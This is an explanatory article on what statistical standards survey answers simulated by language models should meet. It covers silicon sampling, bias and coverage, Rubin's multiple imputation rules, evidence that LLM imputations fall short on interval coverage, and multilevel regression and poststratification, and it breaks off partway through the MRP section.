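# What statistical standards should simulated survey respondents from language models meet?

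## What is a simulated survey respondent?

A simulated respondent is a set of survey answers that a language model, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude, gives in the role of a described person. A researcher writes a description of someone, adds a survey question and records which answer option the model picks. After a few thousand descriptions, the researcher has a file that looks like opinion poll results, with a row for each simulated person and a column for each question. Researchers also call a simulated respondent a "synthetic respondent" and the whole file a "silicon sample".

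Simulated respondents are attractive mostly because they are cheap. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu et al., 2026) notes that survey response rates have dropped over recent decades while the price of a completed interview has kept rising. A language model can fill in a short questionnaire for about a cent. Statisticians already have strict tests for numbers that nobody collected directly, such as values filled in for gaps in a dataset or estimates of opinion in a district where a survey reached only a dozen people. Simulated respondents raise the related question of when an answer that no person gave can count as evidence of what people think.

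### How researchers make one

The prompt describes the person to simulate. This description, called a persona, usually copies the age, sex, education and other traits of someone who took a real survey, so that the simulated sample has the same mix of people as the human one. Researchers can also draw personas from census tables or let the model invent them. With invented personas, both the mix of people and their answers need checking, according to Hou and Wang (2026) in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*. For *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) copied 14 characteristics, including home language, parents' schooling and religion, from the 2,012 Singapore respondents to the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs.

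A simulated respondent's performance depends a good deal on which traits its persona includes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a case study of the 2024 US presidential vote in which attitudes such as party identification and ideology had the strongest and most consistent effect. This finding is of little help to a researcher who starts from US census data, because the census does not ask about party.

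Next comes the prompt. Here is a short invented one:

> You are a 71-year-old woman living in a mid-sized city. You finished secondary school, you are retired and you have two grown children. A researcher asks for your opinion. Should the city close its centre to private cars on Sundays? Choose one: (1) Favour, (2) Oppose, (3) Not sure. Reply with the number only.

A researcher can give the model survey questions one at a time, clearing its memory after each, or all at once. Of 75 preprints that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 66 used the first method. In their own test with GPT-5.4, asking all the questions at once halved the cost, took about a seventh of the time and was no less accurate. Simulated means differed from human means by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 when the questions were asked separately.

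Researchers then have to turn the model's output into data. The simplest way is to record the one option that the model writes. A researcher with access to the model's word probabilities can instead read off how likely each option was to come next, say 0.30 for "Favour" and 0.58 for "Oppose". A third way is to ask the model to state the whole distribution in its answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variants of these methods on US and German surveys from 2016 to 2025, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models of the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Forcing the model to pick one valid option best matched individual people's answers. On three vote-choice datasets, it raised a 0-to-1 accuracy score by 0.15 to 0.24 compared with the popular method of reading the first word's probabilities. Stated distributions came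 closest to the spread of answers within groups. The choice of method, which has no counterpart in a human interview, therefore changed the results considerably. These models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, and the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and many researchers therefore run each prompt several times. Lam and colleagues ran every persona 30 times, which gave them 60,360 records per mode. These repeats do not add people to the sample. For *K* personas with *r* answers each, Hou and Wang give the variance of the simulated average as (*A* + *B*/*r*)/*K*, where *A* is the variance between personas and *B* is the variance among repeated answers from the same persona. Collecting more answers from each persona reduces only the *B*/*r* term.

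Finally the researcher weights and tabulates. Suppose the question about Sunday traffic went to 100 personas in each of three age groups:

| Age group | Share of adults | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 35% | 62 | 28 | 10 |
| 40–64 | 40% | 48 | 41 | 11 |
| 65 and over | 25% | 30 | 58 | 12 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 48.4% | 40.7% | 10.9% |

An unweighted count would put support at 46.7%, but it overrepresents the oldest group, which gave a third of the answers and makes up only a quarter of adults. The weighted row shows the topline, which is the percentage of the whole population giving each answer.

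### Personas, digital twins and fine-tuned models

A demographic persona describes a type of person, and thousands of real people may fit it. A digital twin is based on one real person's earlier answers or interview, so a researcher can check it against that person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They then put the transcripts, which averaged 6,491 words, into the prompt of Claude Opus 5.5. Ku and colleagues instead used 28 answers that each respondent had already given in a 2024 Taiwanese election study, and had three open-weight models predict 14 other answers.

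Twins can predict individuals better than demographics do, but each one needs a human interview or questionnaire first, which reduces the savings. Hou and Wang note that if the interview already covered the topic of the test question, the model is retrieving an answer, which can be mistaken for predicting one.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on human survey answers. The fine-tuned model can then play either demographic personas or twins. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants' answers. If a model was trained on human answers to the question under study, it has information that an ordinary prompted model lacks, so the fair comparison is with a regression fitted to the same answers.

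### The first silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) introduced silicon sampling, using OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Its benchmark was the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. Argyle and colleagues turned the traits of ANES respondents into short first-person backstories that stopped just before the name of the candidate the person had voted for. They then took GPT-3's probabilities for the next word and added up those for words that referred to the same candidate.

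GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39% in 2012, 43% in 2016 and 47% in 2020. The ANES figures were 40%, 48% and 41%. The match was weak among pure independents, who lean towards neither party, so their backstories lacked the strongest clue to how they voted. In another test, the model received 11 of a person's survey answers and had to produce a twelfth. Ku and colleagues observe that this test compared patterns across the sample, so it did not show whether the model gave each person's actual answer.

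Argyle and colleagues called the property they were looking for "algorithmic fidelity" and gave it four criteria:

- Readers cannot tell the model's text from human text (the "social science Turing test").
- Readers can work out the persona's traits from the answer (backward continuity).
- The answer follows naturally from the persona in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
- Relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in human data (pattern correspondence).

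These criteria shaped much of the work that followed, but a survey statistician would find them too weak. Three of them concern whether the text is plausible. The fourth, pattern correspondence, concerns populations but sets no limit on how large a mismatch may be. None of the four tests whether the stated uncertainty is correct.

### Bias, sampling error and coverage

Suppose that 45% of a population favours a policy and that a model, answering for a correct mix of personas, favours it 50% of the time. The five-point gap is bias: the difference between the truth and what the method would give on average over endless repetitions. Variance is the scatter of the results from one repetition to the next. When that scatter arises because a study draws a limited number of people or answers, statisticians speak of sampling error. For *M* independent simulated answers, the expected squared error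 is

σ²/*M* + bias²,

where σ² is the variance of a single answer, here 0.25. With 100 answers the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 7.1 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is 5.2. A million answers would still leave it at 5.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a procedure meant to contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. Coverage is how often it does. Hou and Wang calculated that, in this case, the interval contains the true 45% in 81.4% of repetitions with 100 simulated answers, but in only 10.9% with 1,000. The larger sample gives a narrower interval, about three points either side, around the wrong number, so a simulation can look more precise as its intervals become less trustworthy.

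Human polls have biases too, since some people never answer and others misreport. But their sampling error shrinks as more people take part, whereas a simulator's error on a given question is fixed, according to *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), and is often similar across related questions.

Two biases can also offset each other. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, the population consists of two equal groups, with 30% and 70% in favour of a policy, so the true topline is 50%. The simulated file draws 70% of its personas from the first group, and its groups favour the policy at 40% and 80%. The resulting topline is 52%, close to the true figure. Weighting the two groups equally corrects their shares but not their answers, and moves the topline to 60%.

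### Five uses, five kinds of error

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate. The same simulated dataset can be accurate for one estimand and inaccurate for another. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) compared four models' simulated answers with those of respondents to a 2024 Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, on AI at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the individual respondents' answers, but the other models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast) sometimes came closer to the spread of human answers.

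When simulated respondents replace a survey, the estimand is usually the topline, so any bias directly affects the published figure. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points, so a simulation that is typically five points off is a worse choice even if it is free. Because the study includes no human answers, nobody can detect the error.

A language model can also be used to fill in only the answers that real respondents skipped. If a tenth of the answers are missing and the model's versions are five points too high on average, the overall result will be half a point too high. But the estimand is whatever an analyst later computes from the completed file, which may be a correlation or a regression slope. For those, the spread of the filled-in answers matters as much as their average.

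Simulated respondents could in principle improve estimates for small groups. A national poll may include only 50 women over 70, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A simulation with a moderate bias could be more accurate, but 50 people are also too few to measure that bias well. An accurate overall estimate doesn't show that the estimates for each group are accurate. Suppose support is 30% in one half of the population and 70% in the other, and the model gives 50% for both. Its overall estimate is exactly right, but it misses the 40-point difference between the halves.

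Simulated respondents can be used to predict the results of survey experiments, in which one random group reads one text and a second reads another. The aim is to estimate the difference between the two groups' answers. A bias that is equal in both groups cancels out, but any exaggeration or dampening of the effect remains. A model that doubled every effect would still correctly identify the most persuasive of ten messages, but a researcher who used its estimates to choose a sample size would recruit far too few people.

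Researchers piloting a questionnaire need to decide which draft questions to keep, and a rough ranking may be enough for that. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey went into the field, so the model could not have memorised the results. Its ranking of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the human ranking. However, it predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, when 37.5% had. An error that large would be unacceptable in an opinion poll but is tolerable in a first screening. Success also depended on what was being estimated, since the model did not reliably identify which questions would produce the most varied answers.

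### Four positions

The most ambitious position is that simulated respondents can substitute for human ones once they have matched people on similar questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this "validate-then-simulate". Its supporters hope to reach small minorities and elites, run questionnaires too long for people to finish, and survey people from the past. The paper rejects this approach for research that tests a hypothesis, because agreement on old questions cannot rule out a systematic error on a new one. The objection is strongest for the populations supporters most hope to simulate, whose real answers are scarce or impossible to collect.

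Others, including Wei and Zhu (2026) in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, would use simulation to supplement human data. Predictions can be too high or too low on average and still be useful if they rise and fall with the true answers and researchers use a human sample to measure and correct the error.

More cautious researchers accept simulation only as a pilot tool and want people to supply every result that matters. Some would restrict even pilot use. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) endorses language models for guessing the direction of an effect, but recommends a conventional statistical model for working out how many participants a study needs.

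The fourth position is that a simulated answer is a prediction and should never be called a measurement. Pew Research Center, the US polling organisation, does not simulate public opinion in its reporting. In September 2026 it published a test of whether AI can stand in for survey-takers, and the answer given in the title was "Not Really". Pew also objects on principle. In a question-and-answer article that May, it allowed that AI may come to imitate people's answers more closely, but maintained that "a core philosophical point of polling is that we ask real people". Better models could settle much of the dispute among the other three camps, but they would not resolve this objection. The position still allows some uses of simulation. Wei and Zhu could accept it without changing their method, which uses the model only to predict and the survey to measure.

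## Do language models meet the standard for imputing missing answers?

On the evidence so far, language models do not yet meet the standard. Imputation, or filling gaps in a survey, is easier than simulating the whole survey because real people still supply most of the answers. It has a long-established statistical standard, but few studies of language models apply it. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six models and more than five million imputed answers. The best model's estimates were about as accurate as those of a statistical method that takes seconds on a laptop, but the model's 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 91% of the time.

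The standard comes largely from the statistician Donald Rubin. His 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data* distinguished the ways data go missing, and his 1987 book *Multiple Imputation for Nonresponse in Surveys* explained how to fill the gaps and calculate the resulting uncertainty. In a 1996 review, *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, Rubin argued that a method should be judged by whether an analysis of the completed data gives valid results, not by how many missing values it guesses correctly.

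Stef van Buuren, who co-wrote the widely used imputation software mice, turned this into practical measures in the textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* (2018). A good method has little bias and coverage of about 95%, and coverage below 90% counts as poor. Narrow intervals are an advantage only if the method's coverage is adequate.

### Three ways for answers to go missing

Suppose half the population favours a new tax and some respondents give no answer to the question about it. Following Rubin, statisticians distinguish three mechanisms:

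- Missing completely at random (MCAR): the gaps are due to chance, for example because the survey put the question to a random half of its respondents. The remaining answers are a smaller sample but still a fair one.
- Missing at random (MAR): despite the name, the gaps follow a pattern, but one that depends only on what the survey recorded. Say the population consists of two equal age groups. In the younger group 70% favour the tax and 60% answer, while in the older group 30% favour it and 90% answer. Support among those who answered is 46%. Each group's answers still represent that group, so imputing within age groups brings the figure back to 50%.
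- Missing not at random (MNAR): the gaps depend on the missing answer itself. If 80% of supporters answer but only 60% of opponents do, observed support is 57%, and nothing in the file shows that this is too high.

Standard imputation methods are designed for answers that are missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR). They can fail when answers are missing not at random (MNAR), because the people who answered are then a poor guide to those who did not. Researchers cannot tell from the survey data alone whether missing answers are MAR or MNAR. A language model may have an advantage under MNAR because its training text contains information about public opinion that the survey lacks.

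### Rubin's rules

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times. The researcher ends up with, say, five completed datasets, which share all the real answers and differ only in the imputed ones, and runs the same analysis on each. Rubin's rules then combine the results. The final estimate is the average of the *m* separate estimates, and its variance is

*T* = *U* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*.

The within-imputation variance, *U*, is the average of the squared standard errors computed from each dataset separately. It reflects the uncertainty that comes from surveying a limited number of people. The between-imputation variance, *B*, is the variance of the *m* estimates, and it reflects the uncertainty about the missing answers.

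Suppose a question has many gaps in a survey of 500 people, and five completed datasets put support at 0.50, 0.54, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.48. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The average is 0.50.
2. *U* is about 0.25/500 = 0.0005.
3. The squared deviations from the average add up to 0.004. Dividing by *m* − 1 = 4 gives *B* = 0.001.
4. *T* = 0.0005 + 1.2 × 0.001 = 0.0017, so the standard error is 0.041.
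5. The interval uses a *t* distribution with (*m* − 1)(1 + *U*/[(1 + 1/*m*)*B*])² degrees of freedom, which is about 8 here. The multiplier is 2.31 and the 95% half-width is 0.095.

Support therefore lies somewhere between about 40% and 60%. Roughly 70% of the total variance comes from the missing answers.

Suppose a language model gives the same answers in every run, as it tends to when a researcher turns off the randomness in its output. Support is then 0.50 in all five datasets, *B* is zero, and the half-width shrinks to 1.96 × √0.0005 = 0.044. The interval is less than half as wide as before, even though the same people have the same answers missing. If the five datasets were copies of one random draw from the earlier example, the estimate's true variance would be *U* + 2*B* = 0.0025, using the earlier value of *B*. The interval would then contain the true value only about 62% of the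 time, even without any bias.

### What makes an imputation proper

Rubin called an imputation method proper if, roughly speaking, the completed datasets give on average the same results as the full data would have, and *B* correctly measures how much uncertainty the missing answers add. The requirement on *B* is hard to meet because the imputation model is itself an estimate.

If a survey asked a question of only 20 of its 220 women over 70, and 12 were in favour, an improper method would give each of the other 200 a 60% chance of being in favour in every dataset. The share in favour among the imputed answers would then vary by about 3.5 percentage points from one dataset to the next. But a sample of 20 has a standard error of 11 points, so the true rate might well be 50% or 70%. A proper method first draws a plausible rate for each dataset, perhaps 52% for one and 71% for another, and then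 draws the answers using that rate. The imputed share now varies by about 11 points, which reflects the uncertainty of a sample of 20.

A researcher who runs a prompt five times uses the same model weights each time, so the variation between runs reflects the randomness in the model's output but not the possibility that the model is wrong about women over 70 in general. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that none of the language models they tested is a proper imputer in Rubin's sense, and neither are several modern statistical methods.

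Näf (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, suggests a way to estimate standard errors for methods that draw realistic values but don't account for uncertainty in their own parameters. The researcher resamples the respondents with replacement, imputes again and recalculates the estimate, repeating this about 30 times. The spread of the estimates then serves as the standard error. This could help when the prompt contains other respondents' answers, because each resample changes the examples in the prompt. It does little for ordinary persona prompting, where the model's information about a group comes entirely from its training and stays the same in every resample.

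### When a model repeats itself

Researchers can calculate *B* directly for an average or a percentage. A single person's answer to a multiple-choice question has no such variance, since "Favour", "Oppose" and "Not sure" are not numbers. van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, proposes entropy as a substitute. If *p*ₖ is the share of runs that give answer *k*, entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

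Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, while a split of five, three and two has an entropy of 1.03 (using natural logarithms). A good imputer's answers should have higher entropy when it has less information.

To test this, van Buuren gave GPT-4o mini 400 factual questions about short passages and asked each one ten times, with all, some or none of the passage included. The entropy of the answers rose as more of the passage was removed, and it was about 80% lower with the full passage than with none. A simpler measure, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, was less sensitive to the missing text. Among questions that depended on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% without it, but the most common answer still made up 52% of responses.

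Entropy also misses some errors. On 41 of the 400 questions, the model without the passage gave the same wrong answer every time, so its entropy was about zero. For example, the passage made clear that "AFC" stood for the American Football Conference, but without it the model kept naming the Asian football body. On another 54 questions, it repeated the correct answer from memory, also with almost no entropy. A model's answers can therefore be consistent because it has the relevant information or because it has a fixed bias, and repeating the prompt cannot show which.

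A survey researcher could try the same check by deleting traits from a persona and seeing whether the answers become more varied. The experiment used an older, small model and questions with one correct answer, so it is unclear how well the result applies to opinions.

### Why the likeliest answer is a poor choice

Suppose 60% of older respondents favour a policy and age is the only useful clue to their views. Filling in every missing answer from this group with "Favour", the most likely answer, is correct 60% of the time. Drawing "Favour" with a probability of 0.6 is correct only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The first method is more accurate, but it puts support among those with missing answers at 100%, while the random draws put it at about 60%, the correct figure.

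Filling gaps with predicted values also distorts estimated relationships between variables. In a simulation, Näf took 5,000 pairs of related values and deleted about half the values of one variable at random. Filling the gaps with a regression's predictions gave an estimated slope of about 1.5, when the true slope was 1. Drawing values at random around the predictions gave 1.03. The predictions all lie on a straight line, so the filled-in variable has too little scatter, and any regression that uses it as a predictor overestimates the slope.

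Holtdirk and colleagues found the same effect in real survey data when they tuned TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. Coverage was 42% when TabPFN-3 filled each gap with the most likely answer and 90% when it drew answers from its predicted probabilities, although the underlying predictions were the same.

Machine-learning papers had also reported encouraging results for imputation with earlier neural networks, mostly on small datasets and using overall accuracy scores. In *Are deep learning models superior for missing data imputation in surveys?*, Wang, Akande and colleagues (2021) tested two such methods on samples of 10,000 households from the 2018 American Community Survey, with 30% of values missing completely at random. Median coverage was below 60% for both methods, and below 30% for continuous variables such as income. One reason was that the networks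 imputed the most common answers too often. An older method based on decision trees took hours, compared with minutes for the networks, but its median coverage was close to 95%.

### Matching the imputation to the analysis

An imputation can work well for one analysis and badly for another. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng introduced the term congeniality in 1994 for the requirement that the imputer's and analyst's models be compatible.

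Suppose an opinion has a correlation of 0.4 with churchgoing, half the answers are missing completely at random, and the persona in the prompt leaves out churchgoing. If none of the other traits predicts churchgoing, the imputed half of the data will show no relationship, and the correlation in the completed file will drop to about 0.2, though the topline could still be perfect. The prompt therefore needs to include every variable that the later analysis will use, including the outcome. Extra information does less harm. Meng showed that when an imputer has correct knowledge that the analyst lacks, the intervals tend to be too wide rather than too narrow.

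An analyst who imputes answers with a regression can see which variables and relationships the model contains, but nobody can list these for a language model. Its answers may rely on associations that are stronger in its training text than in the population. This is especially a problem for public datasets, because the people who impute the missing answers cannot foresee every analysis that others will run.

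### A test on real surveys

Holtdirk and colleagues created gaps on purpose, so that they knew the true answers. Statisticians call this amputation. For each opinion question, the procedure had four steps:

1. Take everyone with complete answers and measure how strongly the opinion predicts political ideology, using a regression slope. This slope serves as the truth.
2. Draw 500 of these people and delete half of their answers to the opinion question.
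3. Fill each gap five times, using 12 background traits that include ideology.
4. Run the regression on the five completed datasets, combine the results with Rubin's rules, and check the slope and its interval against the truth.

The researchers deleted answers at random (MCAR), based on ideology (MAR) or based on the answer itself (MNAR). For MAR and MNAR, they ran one version in which high values were more likely to be deleted and another in which low values were. They chose questions for which MNAR deletions distorted the slope most, so these questions are harder than average.

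The researchers first searched for a good prompt by testing 84 configurations with each of two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a 2021 wave of Pew's American Trends Panel. The configurations differed in which other respondents the prompt included as examples, whether there were 10 or 100 of them, and how the model had to report its answer. The best approach was to include the respondents most similar to the person whose answer was missing and ask the model for a probability for each answer option. A program then drew the imputed answers from those probabilities.

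The main test used 140 questions from 14 other waves of the panel, from 2017 to 2021. The main statistical method for comparison was predictive mean matching, which uses a regression to find a few people who resemble the person whose answer is missing, then copies the real answer from one of them at random. The table gives the median error in the slope, followed by coverage.

| Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
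|---|---|---|---|
| No answers deleted | 0.026 / 96.4% | 0.026 / 96.4% | 0.026 / 96.4% |
| Drop people with gaps | 0.040 / 95.7% | 0.046 / 91.4% | 0.062 / 88.6% |
| Predictive mean matching | 0.038 / 95.7% | 0.047 / 95.4% | 0.052 / 88.4% |
| TabPFN | 0.039 / 94.3% | 0.041 / 88.6% | 0.047 / 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.035 / 90.6% | 0.044 / 88.2% | 0.048 / 87.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.045 / 76.3% | 0.064 / 65.1% | 0.049 / 77.8% |
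| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 0.036 / 84.3% | 0.061 / 78.2% | 0.050 / 84.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no examples | 0.064 / 63.6% | 0.081 / 59.6% | 0.065 / 68.2% |

The strongest language model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. With 100 examples, its errors did not differ significantly from those of predictive mean matching. Its intervals were 16% to 27% narrower, but their coverage was significantly lower under MAR. Predictive mean matching meets van Buuren's 90% rule under both MCAR and MAR, while gpt-oss-120b meets it only under MCAR.

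No method reached 90% coverage under MNAR, where a language model's outside knowledge should have been most useful. That knowledge may have reduced the errors slightly, but not enough to produce valid intervals. Dropping every respondent with a missing answer gave coverage at least as high as the best language model's under all three missingness mechanisms. This is partly because the analysis was a linear regression, and deleting people according to the value of a predictor need not bias a linear regression. The same deletion would have been more likely to bias an estimated percentage.

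Coverage also depended on the topic. Across the 14 waves, it never fell below 86% for predictive mean matching, but it fell as low as 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the worst results in surveys on race and on gender and leadership. On the German election surveys of 2021 and 2025, coverage was 78% for gpt-oss-120b and at least 96% for predictive mean matching. The model did better on a US health survey from the second half of 2024, where its coverage with 100 examples was at least 90% under each mechanism.

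Qwen3-30B-A3B's coverage differed widely between two questions, each tested 100 times. One asked how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top business job. With answers missing completely at random, the model's estimate was off by 0.14 on average, more than the 0.10 half-width of its interval, and the interval covered the true value in only 19 repetitions, compared with 93 for predictive mean matching. On the other question, about how often people see doctored videos or images, the model covered the true value in 96 repetitions and predictive mean matching again in 93. A researcher whose data had real gaps would have no easy way to tell whether the model's intervals were reliable for a given question.

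The failures on the ambition question came from bias, not from intervals too narrow for the natural scatter of the estimates, so more capable models might do better. Much stronger models than gpt-oss-120b exist in late 2026, but the researchers tested only models that can run locally, which keeps survey data private. They also tested only one kind of estimate, with gaps in one variable at a time.

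Computing time is a further obstacle. Imputing one question took between 1 and 7 seconds with the statistical methods, mostly on a laptop. gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples took about 15 minutes on high-end data-centre chips. Näf's resampling method, with 30 rounds, would increase this to more than seven hours per question.

### Good predictions and valid results

Most studies of simulated respondents report how often the model matches people's answers, or how closely the overall distributions agree. Holtdirk and colleagues checked whether a researcher relying on such scores would have chosen the best imputation method.

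The researchers ranked the 84 configurations of Qwen3-30B-A3B by prediction scores and again by error and coverage. The rank correlation of accuracy and macro-F1 with error or coverage never exceeded 0.32, and it was around zero or negative when answers were missing not at random (MNAR). Chance variation limited how high these correlations could go, but the error and coverage rankings each correlated at 0.58 to 0.69 between two halves of the data. For the weaker Qwen3-8B, accuracy and macro-F1 rankings correlated with error rankings at 0.30 to 0.67, close to the maximum possible given chance variation. Prediction scores are therefore sometimes a useful guide, but a researcher would need to run the full test to find out whether they are reliable for a particular model.

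Similarly, in the comparison between methods, a version of multiple imputation based on decision trees had the highest macro-F1 score under MCAR and MAR, but its coverage was only 80% and 85%.

Comparing distributions instead of individual answers worked well when answers were missing at random (MAR) but failed when they were missing not at random (MNAR). Under MNAR, the observed answers are a distorted sample, and any method that learns from them copies the distortion. Models given no examples avoided this problem and came closest to the true distribution of answers, but they had some of the worst coverage because they poorly reproduced the link between opinion and ideology.

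### A contrary result

Kim and Lee (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion in *AI-Augmented Surveys*. Their data come from the General Social Survey, a US study, and include 68,846 people, 3,699 yes-or-no questions and 33 waves from 1972 to 2021.

Other researchers use a language model, Alpaca-7B, without changing it, although they describe their model as fine-tuned. Alpaca-7B turns the wording of each question into a list of numbers. A smaller neural network combines this list with similar lists for the respondent and the year, both learned from the survey, and predicts the probability of a positive answer. Nearly all the information about the respondent therefore comes from the survey, while the language model is used to represent what the question means.

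The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" respondent a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" respondent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Kim and Lee report an AUC of 0.868 for missing answers. Their model beat standard multiple imputation when answers were missing completely at random (MCAR), at random (MAR) and not at random (MNAR). It only slightly beat matrix factorisation, which had an AUC of 0.856. That method uses patterns in the table of answers but not the wording of the questions.

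The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people. Suppose a model gives every "yes" respondent a 0.51 probability of answering "yes" and every "no" respondent 0.49. The AUC is 1, the same as it would be with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. But answers drawn from the first set would be close to coin flips and would lose almost any relationship with other variables. The AUC also doesn't measure whether intervals have the right coverage.

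Kim and Lee compared their estimated percentages for each question and year with the survey figures, and 74% of the estimates were within three percentage points. They also found that the simulated answers varied too little within most demographic groups, which is a common problem. They did not create multiple completed datasets or measure coverage.

The two studies are therefore compatible, since a model can rank people better than standard imputation does and still produce invalid intervals. The models' inputs also differed. Kim and Lee's model learned from each person's answers to many other questions, while Holtdirk's team provided only background traits. Kim and Lee's approach might make a good imputation method if it used random draws and properly allowed for uncertainty in its parameters, but neither study tests this.

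### When nobody has answered the question

A wholly simulated survey is the extreme case of missing data, because every answer to the question is missing. The MAR assumption says that, among people with the same recorded traits *X*, those who did not answer have the same distribution of answers *Y* as those who did:

P(*Y* | *X*, missing) = P(*Y* | *X*, observed).

When nobody has answered a question, no observed answers are available to estimate the imputation model or check it, so the results depend entirely on what the language model learned in training. Matching the personas to the census doesn't change this, because the census contains people's characteristics (*X*) but not their answers to the question (*Y*).

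Real answers also limit the damage from bad imputations. In a survey of 500 people, if a model's answers are five points too high on average and a tenth of the answers are missing, an ordinary 95% interval still contains the true value about 94% of the time. This coverage drops to about 80% when half the answers are missing, and to about 39% when the model supplies every answer. Rubin's rules don't correct this, because *B* measures only how much the model's runs differ from one another, and all of them share the same bias.

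The economist Charles Manski's worst-case bounds lead to the same conclusion without assuming anything about the model. If 10% of answers are missing and half of those who answered are in favour, support among everyone surveyed must be between 45% and 55%. If all the answers are missing, support could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Kim and Lee provide some evidence of how much harder this case is. When they removed questions from the training data altogether, the AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.701. Only 17.5% of the predicted percentages were within five points of the survey figure, compared with 91.9% when just some of the answers were missing. Even this was a fairly easy version of the task, because the model still had the same people's answers to other questions, often on related subjects. A typical silicon sample has only a list of traits. The rows without examples in the earlier table come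 closest to that, and their coverage was between 60% and 78% even though half of the answers in each dataset were real.

Holtdirk and colleagues see a more limited role for language models, in sensitivity analysis. A researcher who suspects that answers are MNAR can impute them under several assumptions and check whether the conclusions change. For instance, the researcher might assume that people who skipped the question are five or ten points less supportive than similar people who answered. A language model could help to choose plausible assumptions while a standard method does the main imputation. A wholly simulated survey has no main imputation, so the researcher has to ask at least some people the actual question, which also makes it possible to measure and correct the model's error.

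## Can simulated respondents match multilevel regression and poststratification?

A researcher who has asked a few hundred people the actual question can already estimate opinion in small groups without a language model, usually with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). MRP combines each group's own answers with a prediction from similar groups, then weights the groups by census counts. Simulated respondents have not yet matched it. The most direct comparison so far, *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026), tested both on a Korean survey of media use. MRP had the lower average error whenever the human sample included at least 100 people. Adding the simulated answers to MRP as a predictor improved its estimates for groups that the sample had missed.

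### How MRP works

MRP divides the population into cells, one for each combination of traits. Two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education and 50 states make 1,600 cells, so a national poll of 1,000 people leaves at least 600 cells empty and puts only one or two people in most of the others. *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) dealt with this by modelling all the cells together. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) extended the approach to estimate opinion in each US state from national polls.

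The method has three steps:

1. Fit a multilevel regression to the survey answers. For a yes-or-no question, the model is P(yes) = logit⁻¹(*α*₀ + *α*[sex] + *α*[age] + *α*[education] + *α*[state]), where logit⁻¹(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The model treats the 50 state terms as draws from one normal distribution with mean zero and variance *σ*²[state], and estimates that variance from the data. It handles the other traits in the same way.
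2. Use the model to predict the share saying yes, *θ*ⱼ, in every cell *j*, including the empty ones.
3. Weight the predictions by *N*ⱼ, the number of people in each cell according to the census: *θ* = Σ *N*ⱼ*θ*ⱼ / Σ *N*ⱼ. For a single state, add up only that state's cells.

The third step limits which traits the model can use, because the researcher has to know how many people in the population have each combination of traits. In *Q: Is a 50-State Poll as Good as 50 State Polls?*, Gelman (2016) suggests combining census and poll data to get these counts, so the model can include traits missing from the census, such as party identification.

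### Partial pooling

The shared normal distribution in the first step leads to partial pooling, which moves each cell's estimate from the cell's own average towards the model's prediction. The estimate moves further when the cell has few respondents. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a simplified version that works directly with percentages.

Suppose that 8 of the 10 respondents in a cell say yes, while the model predicts 0.50 for people with their traits. The variance of a single answer is about 0.25. The variance of the cells' true values around their predictions is 0.01, which means that a typical cell differs from its prediction by ten percentage points. The weight on the cell's own answers is

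*w* = (*n*/0.25) / (*n*/0.25 + 1/0.01).

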